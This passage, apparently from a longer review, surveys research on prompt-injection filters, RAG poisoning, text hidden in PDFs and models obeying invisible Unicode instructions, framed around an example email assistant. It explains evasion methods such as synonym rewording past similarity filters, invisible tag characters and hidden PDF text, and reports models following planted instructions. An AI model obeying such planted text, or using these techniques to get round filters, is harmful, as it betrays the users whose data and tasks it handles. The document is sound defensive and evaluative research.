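The range of disguises tested probably explains much of the difference. Hackett and colleagues covered a wider range than PIDS-Bench, which has no attacks hidden with emoji or tag characters. An attack with a few altered letters leaves most of its wording for the filter to score, whereas one written entirely in invisible characters may leave nothing the filter recognises. High recall on the 405 attacks therefore doesn't show that a filter would catch tag characters. Shire and Kim also assume an attacker who gets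 no feedback from the filter and never revises a text that fails.

Neither study's headline rate shows that a model obeyed anything. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the filter passes it, and they leave the model out of the test. Hackett and colleagues likewise count texts that a filter misclassifies as harmless. They did some checks of whether the altered texts still worked, but they acknowledge that alteration may weaken an attack and call for more rigorous measurement. Both studies therefore measure filter miss rates. (Whether models obey invisible text is the subject of a later section.)

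### The same requests, plain and altered

Oblakov and colleagues tested plain and altered versions of the same requests, a pairing that PIDS-Bench lacks. They took 345 harmful requests in Russian, on subjects such as weapons and drugs, and 450 harmless requests on related subjects. They made eight altered versions of nearly every request, mostly by changing characters, and ran all the versions, plain and altered, through their own filter. These are requests for harmful content, not prompt injections, so the error rates may not carry over to the stranger's email, but the comparison between plain and altered text is still informative.

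The filter missed 4.1% of the harmful requests in plain form and 12.3% on average after alteration. Informal rewording raised the miss rate the most, to 30.7%. Its absence from the filter's training can't fully explain this, because two simple changes of letter case were also absent and raised the rate only to 4.6% and 7.0%. The filter seems to have had more trouble with changed wording than with changed characters, at least among the alterations its developers chose.

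The filter also blocked 5.3% of the 450 harmless requests in plain form and 13.9% of their altered versions. It had blocked only 1.6% of a larger set of plain harmless requests, so the 450 were harder than average even before they were altered.

Oblakov and colleagues ran 14 other filters on the same requests. Of the 15 filters, 12 missed more of the altered harmful requests than of the originals. The three that missed fewer were all versions of Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4, for instance, missed 38% of the originals and 16% of the altered requests, but its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 24%, partly because the harmless requests were harder. The simplest explanation for both changes is that strange-looking text raised the filter's score whether or not the request was harmful.

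The same thing may have happened in PIDS-Bench, where Llama Guard 3-1B caught more of the disguised attacks. We can't tell from the published results, because Shire and Kim's disguised set lacks the control recommended earlier, harmless text in the same disguise.

The developers tried to reduce both kinds of error at once and failed. Over six rounds of added training data, the filters repeatedly caught more disguised harmful requests but also blocked more disguised harmless ones, or blocked fewer harmless ones but missed more harmful ones. All the filters had 0.6 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the limit was the data or the model size.

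This is a developer's report on its own product, and the developer's team wrote the Russian test set and consulted it during development. The report is unusually frank about such problems. For example, it gives a recall of 99.9% on 4,417 Russian prompt injections but notes that at least 27.1% of them overlap with the training data. That recall is therefore not good evidence that the filter would do as well on new attacks.

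### Synonyms and other changes of wording

PIDS-Bench does not test paraphrase directly, which Shire and Kim leave to future work. Its closest test uses attacks that a language model phrased in the vocabulary of four professions. DistilBERT caught more than 99% of the attacks in medical, legal and financial language but only 43.5% of those in programming language. The much simpler word-weighting filter caught 91.6% of the same programming attacks. Among the outside filters, ProtectAI's F1 was 0.90 on the general test set and 0.91 on the four professions, while PromptGuard 2's fell from 0.54 to 0.19. A change of vocabulary can therefore make one filter much less effective and barely affect another, and scores on ordinary test data are of little use in predicting which filters will be affected.

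*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested synonym substitution directly, but on jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Its input filter has two stages. The first compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and blocks it if it is too similar. The second uses a language model to compare the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak methods. The application's own model receives only prompts that pass both stages, and another filter checks its answer.

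The researchers attacked the first stage by having GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the similarity score fell below the threshold. This worked for 232 prompts (16.1%). Only 48 of them (3.3% of the total) also passed the second stage, and 20 (1.4%) produced a jailbreak. Without rewording, 6.9% of the prompts had passed both stages and 4.9% had produced a jailbreak.

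So the synonyms made the attack less successful overall. They also seem to have weakened the prompts. Among those that passed the filter, about 71% of the unaltered prompts succeeded, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that moving a prompt away from known jailbreaks may remove some of what makes it effective. The earlier invented example of a disguised attack had the same trade-off.

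I would not take much comfort from the 1.4%, for several reasons.

The rewording targeted only the first stage, and an attacker who targeted both stages might do better. An attacker also need not reword a prompt that already works, so the 4.9% for unaltered prompts is still achievable. The target model, ChatGLM3-6B, was old and had weak safety training, and a stronger model might respond quite differently to garbled wording.

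Other results in the same study suggest that varied wording does make jailbreaks harder to catch. The full system caught every jailbreak from several well-known fixed templates, but only 76 to 78% of those from two methods that use a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly.

The system blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT. Most were plain requests, such as an email to a professor, so this rate is weak evidence of how it handles harder ones. The reported F1 of 0.958 is a weighted average of the F1 scores for jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and is not comparable with the F1 scores in PIDS-Bench. Checking the input took 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006 per prompt, which would be tolerable for Maria's morning summary but not for some busy chatbots.

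### Harmless messages that look like attacks

The clearest weakness of the filters in PIDS-Bench is that they block harmless text. DeBERTa-v3-FT, the best filter on the general test set, blocked only 1.2% of the harmless texts in that set. It blocked 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had selected from public collections because they touched on security, instructions or the behaviour of models. It blocked 48.1% of 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. A second annotator, who did not know the original labels, checked 200 prompts from these two groups and judged 199 of them harmless, so bad labels do not explain the result.

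Harmless requests can score high on the word-weighting filter because they share vocabulary with attacks. The filter gave a score of 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Even a plain list of suspicious keywords and patterns flagged 22.9% of the harmless lookalikes, though it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the general test set.

Vocabulary only partly explains what DeBERTa-v3-FT blocked. It stopped 59.1% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the others. Format also mattered. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless lookalikes in JSON, which software tools often use to return data, the filter blocked 71.9% of them. An official-sounding opening raised this to 91.8%. They chose these texts to be difficult, so the rates do not predict how much of Maria's mail the filter would block. But a company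 could run into trouble if it tests its filter on chat messages and then uses it on the output of tools.

Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in small steps for each of their three filters, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking no more than 10% of the public prompts. The lowest blocking rate for DeBERTa-v3-FT at that F1 was 22.6%, averaged over five training runs. In the run they examined closely, the filter misclassified 32.1% of all the harmless lookalikes with high confidence, giving them scores of at least 0.9.

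They then retrained with 419 added harmless examples that used security-related language, similar in style to the 600 specially written prompts but not copied from them. The false-positive rate on the specially written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, with no loss of F1 on the general test set. On the public prompts, the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT showed much the same pattern. Its rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones, though the second drop varied too much across training runs to be sure of.

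Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no consistent difference to results on the public prompts. The filters had apparently learned to recognise little beyond the style of the new examples. A company that tested its repaired filter only on examples like those it had added would wrongly believe it had solved the problem. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public collections, which is the obvious next experiment and might work much better.

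### Rare attacks in a million messages

Even a low false-positive rate can produce a great many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an email service handles a million messages, of which 100 contain a prompt injection. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 attacks and misses 10. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, or about 10,000. Precision is

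$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%,$$

so only about one alarm in 112 is real. If a person spent one minute on each alarm, checking them all would take 168 hours.

Higher recall would hardly help, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would still raise the 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000. By the arithmetic used earlier for runs of failures, a team would need to test about 33,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low.

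Shire and Kim make the same calculation for their own filters. If one message in ten were an attack, 89.3% of DeBERTa-v3-FT's alarms would be real. If one in a thousand were an attack, only 7.0% would be real, and the unchanged filter's F1 would drop from 0.988 to about 0.13.

For this reason, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, recommends reporting recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 1%. Liu also found that how 15 filters ranked on that measure in one benchmark was a poor guide to how they ranked in another. A company choosing a filter for Maria's assistant would learn more from testing it on a few weeks of the company's own harmless mail, in the format the assistant receives, than from comparing small differences in F1 scores.

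## Controlled tests with instructions planted in documents

Most of the tests in the previous section gave a filter a prompt on its own. Maria's assistant would receive the stranger's instruction inside an email or a file, surrounded by ordinary text, and perhaps only because a search had found that file. The search may never select the planted text, and the surrounding words may make the instruction harder for a filter to recognise.

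### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Suppose Maria's firm keeps several thousand files, such as contracts, price lists and old correspondence, and she asks the assistant for the paper supplier's bank details. The files won't all fit in one prompt, and they weren't in the model's training data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the files first and gives the model only the passages that look relevant.

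Before Maria asks anything, a program extracts the text from each file and cuts it into chunks, often of a few hundred tokens. A small model then turns each chunk into an embedding. In the first section, an embedding was a list of numbers for one token, but here it represents a whole chunk, and chunks on similar subjects get similar lists.

When the question arrives, the same small model turns it into an embedding $q$, and a program called a retriever compares it with the embedding $d$ of every stored passage. A common measure is cosine similarity,

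$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The retriever keeps the $K$ passages with the highest scores, typically a handful. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders them. The application then puts the system prompt, the question and the chosen passages into a single prompt, and the model writes an answer. None of these steps checks who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

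### Retrieved, then believed or obeyed

A planted passage works only if the retriever selects it and it then changes the answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. When Maria asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads every message, so the retrieval condition is almost certain to hold. But when the retriever selects only a few passages from a collection of several thousand files, the planted one has to outrank nearly all the genuine ones.

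*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) divides the path from planted passage to altered answer into three steps: the retriever finds the passage, the reranker keeps it, and the passage changes the answer. Tests often give the planted text directly to the model, which measures only the last step and assumes the first two succeed. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that earlier poisoning attacks lost much of their effect once a system split documents into chunks and reranked them, although an attacker who plans for those steps can preserve more of it.

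### Falsehoods and instructions

A poisoned document may contain a falsehood, which the model has to believe, or an instruction, which it has to obey.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared planted falsehoods with planted instructions on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of real search queries. The retriever chose five passages for each question, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer that the system did not give without an attack, then counted how often the planted texts produced it. Two kinds of planted falsehood succeeded for 62% and 64% of the questions, and two kinds of planted instruction succeeded for 94% and 97%.

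The falsehoods came from PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that started much of this research. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), it originally succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question. Zhang and colleagues used a different model because the one in the original experiments is no longer available, and they think this probably explains their lower figures.

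Some defences worked much better against one kind of text than the other. These are the success rates for the simpler version of each attack:

| Planted text | No defence | InstructRAG: the model explains how the passages support its answer | AstuteRAG: the model weighs the passages against its own knowledge | TrustRAG: removes suspiciously similar passages and resolves conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
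| Falsehoods | 62% | 57% | 58% | 5% |
| Instructions | 94% | 41% | 42% | 3% |

Asking the model to reason about its evidence more than halved the success rate of planted instructions but barely changed that of planted falsehoods. That makes sense, because an order to give a certain answer is not evidence for it, whereas a false statement in a neutral tone looks like evidence. TrustRAG did well against both, but Kumar and Sahaym found that its first stage removed an average of 24% of harmless passages across four collections.

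GPT-4o-mini is old and fairly weak, but a newer, stronger model can also be misled by the documents it retrieves. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with outdated documents, which no attacker had planted. Without documents, the model answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. The outdated documents misled it in 74 of 83 cases in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 15 in policy and 2 of 18 in programming. The samples outside medicine are too small to rank those fields. Training against prompt injection would not address this risk, because an outdated document contains no instruction that the model could be trained to ignore.

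### What else the collection holds

The same attack can succeed or fail depending on the other documents. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with a moderate number of added passages containing the correct answers, the success rate of the simpler falsehood attack fell from 62% to 11%. With a larger number, it fell to 3%. The planted texts had become much harder to retrieve. A score for how well the retriever's choices matched the planted texts, with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. The most durable of the 13 attacks still succeeded for 50% of the questions with the moderate number of additions and 20% with the larger number.

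A fact that appears in many of Maria's files is therefore harder to falsify than one that appears once, but a supplier's account number may well appear in only one contract.

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied the design of the system instead. They tested 432 configurations, every combination of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of $K$, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, two chunk sizes, two amounts of overlap between chunks, and two models. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice.

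The share of questions for which planted text reached the prompt was 9 percentage points higher when the system retrieved five passages instead of two. It was 17 points lower with a retriever that follows links between documents than with one that matches keywords. Chunk size and overlap made little difference within the narrow range tested.

The choice of model had the largest average effect on attack success, which was 17 points higher with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout. About half of the difference came from questions that Llama 4 Scout declined to answer, and the rest from questions it answered correctly. A model that flags unreliable evidence is safer here, though too many warnings would annoy Maria.

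Adding a clean second database reduced attack success by 4 points, and poisoning both databases raised it by 6. These averages apply to one attack on 100 pairs of similar questions, and the effects depended heavily on one another. Retrieving more passages often helped the attack when the retriever was weak. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving more passages did not help most attacks on their enlarged collections, because the extra passages also included correct answers.

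Success without any defence can also be far lower. In *RAGuard* (2026), which also used Natural Questions, attacks on ordinary retrievers succeeded for only 2.9 to 10.1% of the attackable questions. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the planted texts were rewritten versions of genuine documents, not PoisonedRAG's passages. Each condition had between 33 and 190 attackable questions, too few to explain why success was lowest when the collection held the most poison. A general "success rate of RAG poisoning" means little when results on the same question set range from 3% to 97%.

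### A clue that the test data gave away

Researchers who test filters for planted documents usually have to write the documents themselves, and may accidentally make them easy to recognise. PoisonedRAG's published code, for example, starts every planted passage with the exact target question. A filter can learn to catch that repetition without learning anything about false or hostile content. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and could confirm that 8 used planted texts that contained the question. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

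To see how much the clue mattered, they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the passages for their target questions, so an attacker would lose little by leaving it out. But the miss rate of one published filter rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. (The filter is also called RAGuard but has no connection with the study above.)

The AUROC, a common score for filters, is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It measures how well a filter ranks texts, regardless of the threshold used to block them. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter and tested it on planted medical texts, before and after removing a difference in length that gave the attacks away. After the change, the AUROC was still 0.953, but the miss rate at the filter's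 threshold had risen from zero to 98.6%. The attacks still ranked above most harmless texts, but nearly all of them now scored below the threshold. With a new threshold that blocked 5% of harmless texts, the filter would have missed 32.1% of attacks.

Before trusting a test result, Kumar and Sahaym propose checking how often the planted text repeats the question and how much its length differs from the length of genuine documents. These checks can give warning signs but not reliable forecasts, since they predicted the wrong direction for 40 of the 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence.

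### Words that the reader does not see

Extracting text from a file, the first step of retrieval, can give Maria's assistant words that she never saw. A PDF stores text with instructions for drawing it, such as its position, font and colour, and these can make some words invisible on screen. An extraction program collects the words but discards most of the drawing instructions, so the invisible words look like the rest. For example, Maria might open a supplier's price list and see only prices, while her assistant also receives a hidden sentence. Removing unusual Unicode characters would leave that sentence intact, because its letters are ordinary.

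Whether hidden words reach the model depends on how the application reads the page. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested several common tools with text that was invisible or too small to notice. Tools that read the text stored in the PDF passed on the invisible words, while optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from a picture of the page, did not.

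The same study measured the effect on language models that review scientific papers. Hidden instructions raised acceptance rates to as much as 100%, but many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of the attack's effect. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) used ratings, which leave more room for change. Across 1,441 papers, an embedded request for a favourable review raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21.

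The format in which a model receives a page also matters. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) replayed injections found on real web pages to 13 models. The injections took effect in 3.9% of cases when the model received the page as plain text, 1.1% when it received the HTML code, and 0.2% when it received the server's raw response. Many of these instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not show, and conversion to plain text had removed the code that marked them as hidden. The code and the raw responses were also much longer than the plain text, and some models failed because the page did not fit in their input, so part of the difference does not reflect resistance to the injections.

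If extraction removes the evidence that text was invisible, a filter could inspect the file before extraction. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this idea, with 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 original documents. A third of the files contain a hidden instruction. The rest are clean originals and harmless counterparts of the injected files. All versions of a document are kept together in either the training data or the test data.

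Meta's PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the hidden instructions in the test set. A detector that used both the text and the drawing instructions caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4.0%), for an F1 of 0.960. The better of two models that used the drawing instructions alone had an F1 of 0.651.

This comparison probably exaggerates how much the lost evidence matters, because Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained their detector on the benchmark but used PromptGuard as Meta released it. PromptGuard 2 had also caught only 36.9% of ordinary attacks in PIDS-Bench, which had no attacks hidden in PDFs. A simple text-only model that they trained on the same data scored perfectly, but it had learned markers that the generating program left in the planted text, so they rightly disregard its score.

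The detector also did badly on some ways of hiding text that were not in its training data. For one of them, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. All the files were synthetic and one page long, and nobody revised an attack after it failed.

*PhantomLint* (2025) describes a detector that compares the text a document displays with the text a program extracts from it. The detector flagged all 26 test documents (16 PDFs and 10 web pages), which covered many hiding methods. With so few documents, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 11%.

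### Filters set on prompts and used on documents

A company that buys a ready-made filter has to choose a threshold, probably using whatever test data is at hand, usually standalone prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measures how filters with thresholds set this way perform on documents. It covers three released filters: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's PromptGuard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that the filter blocked 1% of the harmless texts in a collection of direct prompts, then kept that threshold for every other test.

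The documents were emails and tables from BIPIA, a public benchmark of indirect injection, each with one instruction added at the end. Biswas used 210 injections. Sixty inserted harmful content, such as a scam or misinformation. The other 150 changed the model's behaviour without adding anything harmful, for example by making it answer in another language or in emoji. Biswas left out BIPIA's other categories, such as requests to recommend a book, because a filter would arguably be right to pass them.

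| Filter | Threshold | Behaviour-changing injections missed | Harmful injections missed | Harmless documents blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 69.3% | 65.0% | 39.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 0.004 | 69.3% | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 0.021 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 2.7% |

ProtectAI-v2 blocked 39.7% of the harmless documents but only 30.7% of those with a behaviour-changing injection, which is worse than blocking documents at random. Its AUROC on this group was 0.42, also below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

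All three thresholds are far below the common default of 0.5, and raising them would let more attacks through, so unusually lenient thresholds don't explain these results. The filters also missed 53 to 84% of direct injections at the same thresholds, so the problem is not limited to documents. They missed only 1 to 14% of jailbreaks, which were probably closer to their training data.

### Confident misses

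A filter's score is often read as a measure of confidence, so that a score of 0.001 seems to guarantee a safe email. Biswas therefore measured how low the scores of the missed attacks were. If $M$ is the set of attacks that a filter misses and $p_i$ is the score it gives to attack $i$, severity is

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1-p_i).$$

A severity near 1 means the filter scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00, whether the filter missed few attacks or nearly all of them.

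Most of that consistency is built into the measure. A missed attack has a score below the threshold $t$, so its severity must be greater than $1-t$. With a threshold of 0.004, severity would exceed 0.996 for any filter. Biswas acknowledges this and checked that the missed attacks did not score just below the threshold. Their average scores ranged from about 0.001 to 0.007.

If a company sent doubtful messages to a person for review, say those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, the reviewer would see none of the missed attacks because those attacks scored too low.

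The usual way to check whether scores are trustworthy is calibration. A filter is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the texts to which it gives a score of 0.2 really are attacks. To calculate the pooled calibration error, researchers sort all the texts, harmful and harmless, into bins by score. In each bin $b$ they compare the average score, $\text{conf}_b$, with the actual share of attacks, $\text{acc}_b$, and they weight each gap by the number of texts in the bin, $n_b$, out of a total of $N$:

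$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|.$$

Suppose a filter gives each of 10,000 emails a score of 0.01, and 100 of them contain an injection. All the emails fall into one bin, where the average score and the share of attacks are both 0.01. The calibration error is therefore zero, but the filter misses all 100 attacks, each with a severity of 0.99.

Biswas proves more generally that if a filter confidently misses $m$ attacks, they add at most $m/N$ to the pooled error, so their contribution shrinks towards zero as the number of harmless texts grows. Severity doesn't change, because its calculation excludes the harmless texts.

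The larger PromptGuard 2 model had a pooled error of 0.062 on the harmful injections, low enough to pass many audits, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Averaging hid almost all of that error because only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, and 0.907 × 60/838 is about 0.065.

The pooled figure is true: most documents with a low score are harmless, because most documents are. But it reflects the mix of documents more than the filter's ability to find an attack among them, which is what Maria's firm is paying for.

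### How many of the missed injections worked

Biswas also tested whether two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, would follow the injections when asked to summarize all 210 documents. The 7B model followed 41% of the injections and the 3B model 43%. Where possible, a program checked the result, for instance by looking for emoji or non-English text, and a model judged the rest. These checks produced almost no false positives on documents without injections.

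ProtectAI-v2 missed 143 of the 210 injections, or about 68%, and the 7B model obeyed 38% of those it missed. The share that got through both is therefore

$$0.68 \times 0.38 \approx 0.26.$$

The two rates can be multiplied here because they come from the same texts, so the earlier warning about combining separate studies doesn't apply. For the other pairs of filter and model, the combined figure ranged from 23% to 42%.

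The injections that ProtectAI-v2 caught were not clearly more dangerous than those it missed. The 7B model would have followed 46% of the caught injections, compared with 38% of the missed ones, and the confidence intervals overlap. Of all the injections that worked on that model, the filter had let 64% through.

The 41% rate should be interpreted with care because both models followed all 30 injections that asked for emoji in the answer, and these account for about a third of the successes. Without them, the 7B model's rate would be about 31%. Adding emoji to a summary is also much less harmful than stealing an invoice. The models date from 2024, ran in compressed form, and had no warning in the system prompt about instructions in documents, so current commercial models would probably follow such instructions less often.

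Biswas also gives an oddly short median length for the test documents, at 19 tokens or roughly one sentence. Either the documents were much shorter than real emails or the count left out the surrounding text.

### Harmful wording and misplaced instructions

The table above suggests a reason for the misses, since the larger PromptGuard 2 model caught most injections with harmful content and few of the others. Biswas tested this directly by crossing two factors. The instructions had either harmful or innocent wording, and they stood either alone or inside a document. These are the average scores:

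| Filter | Innocent wording, alone | Innocent wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction to the assistant is normal in a user's prompt but out of place in a supplier's price list. A filter that detected this would give higher scores to instructions in documents than to those in prompts. Only one pair of scores showed this increase, from 0.001 to 0.005, which is too small to matter. Inside a document, all three filters scored harmful wording higher than innocent wording. Biswas concludes that they react more to harmful content than to misplaced instructions.

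That description fits the larger PromptGuard 2 model best. ProtectAI-v2 scored innocent instructions higher than harmful ones when they stood alone, so it must respond to something besides harmfulness. Its main weakness seems to be its sensitivity to the surrounding document, which reduced the score of an innocent instruction from 0.523 to 0.070. A test with text of equal length showed that the coherence of the surrounding text caused the drop, not its length.

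This is awkward for the email case, where the only thing wrong with the request for invoices is who made it.

A larger model may do better if the company sets its threshold properly. Biswas also used Qwen2.5-7B as a filter, asking it whether each text contained an injection and using the probability of "yes" as the score. At the threshold chosen on direct prompts, it missed 80.5% of the behaviour-changing injections. But it blocked only 0.1% of the harmless documents, and its AUROC was 0.909, so a lower threshold could catch many more injections. Changing the threshold did not fix ProtectAI-v2. When Biswas set it to block 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99.3% of the injections, because its scores for harmless documents and those with injections overlapped almost completely.

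### A perfect score that did not last

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports similar trouble with a quite different design. It tests prompt-shield, an open-source tool that Munirathinam develops, which combines many detectors. One detector, which borrows from forensic linguistics, divides a document into overlapping windows, measures the writing style in each, and raises an alarm if the style changes sharply from one window to the next. This approach is attractive because it looks for text that doesn't belong, whatever instructions that text contains.

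The style detector reached an F1 of 1.000 on a synthetic benchmark that Munirathinam built knowing what the detector measures. The benchmark's planted instructions used capital letters and a commanding tone in the middle of calm business prose. Munirathinam then generated 50 new business documents, including emails, meeting notes and wiki pages. Thirty contained an injection paraphrased into the same polite tone as the surrounding text. The detector caught none of them, and its F1 fell to 0.000. It also flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, both wiki pages, where a list followed by ordinary paragraphs can look like a change of author.

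The combined system caught 22 of the 30 injections, a recall of 0.733, and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, which gave it an F1 of 0.815. The style detector contributed nothing to the recall, and the tool's language-model classifier was switched off for this test. The detections came from fixed patterns and from a detector that compares a text with known attack phrases and allows for synonyms. Combining different kinds of detector therefore helped, at least when one of them failed completely. The false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for an ordinary inbox, as the earlier arithmetic on rare attacks showed, but 20 clean documents are too few to measure it well.

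The system caught all 18 injections that tried to send data out, give the model a new role or misuse a tool. It caught three of the six that tried to override instructions and only one of the six that asked for the system prompt. Munirathinam notes that the injections in these last two groups read most like legitimate requests.

The 30 injections are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A program generated the documents from templates, and only eight templates supplied the injections for all five groups. At least two groups must therefore have had a single wording, so catching six injections out of six may mean recognising the same sentence six times. Munirathinam's interval of about 15 percentage points either side of the recall assumes 30 independent attacks, so it is probably too narrow.

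A larger test in the same study gave broadly similar results. Munirathinam ran the tool's fixed patterns on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks, none of which had been used to design the tool. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of those that tried to extract data, but only about 37% of indirect injections that looked like ordinary requests.

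## Controlled tests of whether models obey invisible text

Suppose the stranger writes the request for Maria's invoices entirely in invisible characters, and the filter lets the email pass. For the attack to work, the characters must still reach the model, and the model must decode them and follow the request.

Yeung (2026) explains in *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* how a model can work out what invisible characters spell. When a tokeniser has no token for a rare character, it uses tokens for the bytes that store the character. For tag characters, those bytes differ from letter to letter, and a model trained on enough text can learn the pattern.

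### A trivia quiz with two answers

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each a request to reply with a particular wrong answer. A person would see only the question. A program searched each response for the correct answer and the hidden one, and counted the model as obeying only if the hidden answer appeared without the correct one.

Graves hid the requests in two ways, with zero-width characters or with tag characters, and gave the models four levels of help:

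- no hint
- a hint that hidden characters were present
- full instructions for reading them
- full instructions, with a more aggressive hidden request that told the model to disregard everything before it

Including a control with no hidden text, each question had nine versions, making 270 cases. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered them with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times each, producing 8,308 graded responses.

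| Model | Obeyed, no code tool | Obeyed, with code tool | Obeyed, zero-width characters | Obeyed, tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

The first two columns of figures average over both kinds of character and all four levels of help. The last two average over trials with and without the tool.

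Four of the five models obeyed invisible text much more often when they had the code tool. Models are slow and error-prone at turning invisible characters back into letters, but a short program can do it easily, and when models obeyed, their responses typically contained such a program. Other tools, such as the contact lookup and email that Maria's assistant has, wouldn't help a model read the stranger's message.

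Graves also ranks the models in a list labelled as trials with tools, which gives Sonnet 47.4% and Opus 30.1%. Those figures don't match the table but are close to the average of the rates with and without the tool, so the label is almost certainly a mistake. The order of the models is the same either way.

### Reading on request and obeying unprompted

Without a hint, each model obeyed at most 1.1% of the time when it had no code tool, and between 0 and 11% of the time when it had one. Nearly all the obedience in the table therefore comes from trials in which Graves told the model about the hidden text. With the tool and either of the first two hints, Opus obeyed every request in tag characters. Its average of 51.1% combines trials without a hint, in which it rarely obeyed, with trials that included one, in which it must have obeyed roughly two times in three.

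Graves matches the unhinted trials to an attacker who controls only the content that the application reads, like Maria's stranger. The hinted trials match an attacker who can also influence the rest of the prompt, perhaps by writing the description of a tool that the assistant loads. The second attacker needs much more access, which an application that loads no outside tools may not give anyone. Graves therefore uses the hinted results to measure whether models can decode hidden text, and the unhinted results to measure whether they obey it without a hint.

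In some of the hinted trials, following the hidden instruction may not count as a prompt injection. The hint that hidden characters were present came in the system prompt, which models learn to rank above everything else. A model told by its operator that a message contains a hidden instruction could reasonably conclude that the operator wants it followed.

The low unhinted rate of 1.1% does not prove safety either. It is one success in 90 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Even a low rate might be enough for an attacker who can send hundreds of emails.

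### Characters that may never have arrived

GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of the harmless zero-width requests when it had both the code tool and a hint, but almost none of those in tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, a post on a security researcher's blog, reports that OpenAI removes tag characters from its models' input. That explanation is simpler than the difference between the two companies' tokenisers that Graves suspects. It also seems likelier, because a model that can write a program to decode the zero-width version should be able to decode tag characters too. If OpenAI does remove them, the near-zero rate doesn't show how GPT-5.2 treats a hidden instruction that it receives.

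### What the wording of the hidden request changed

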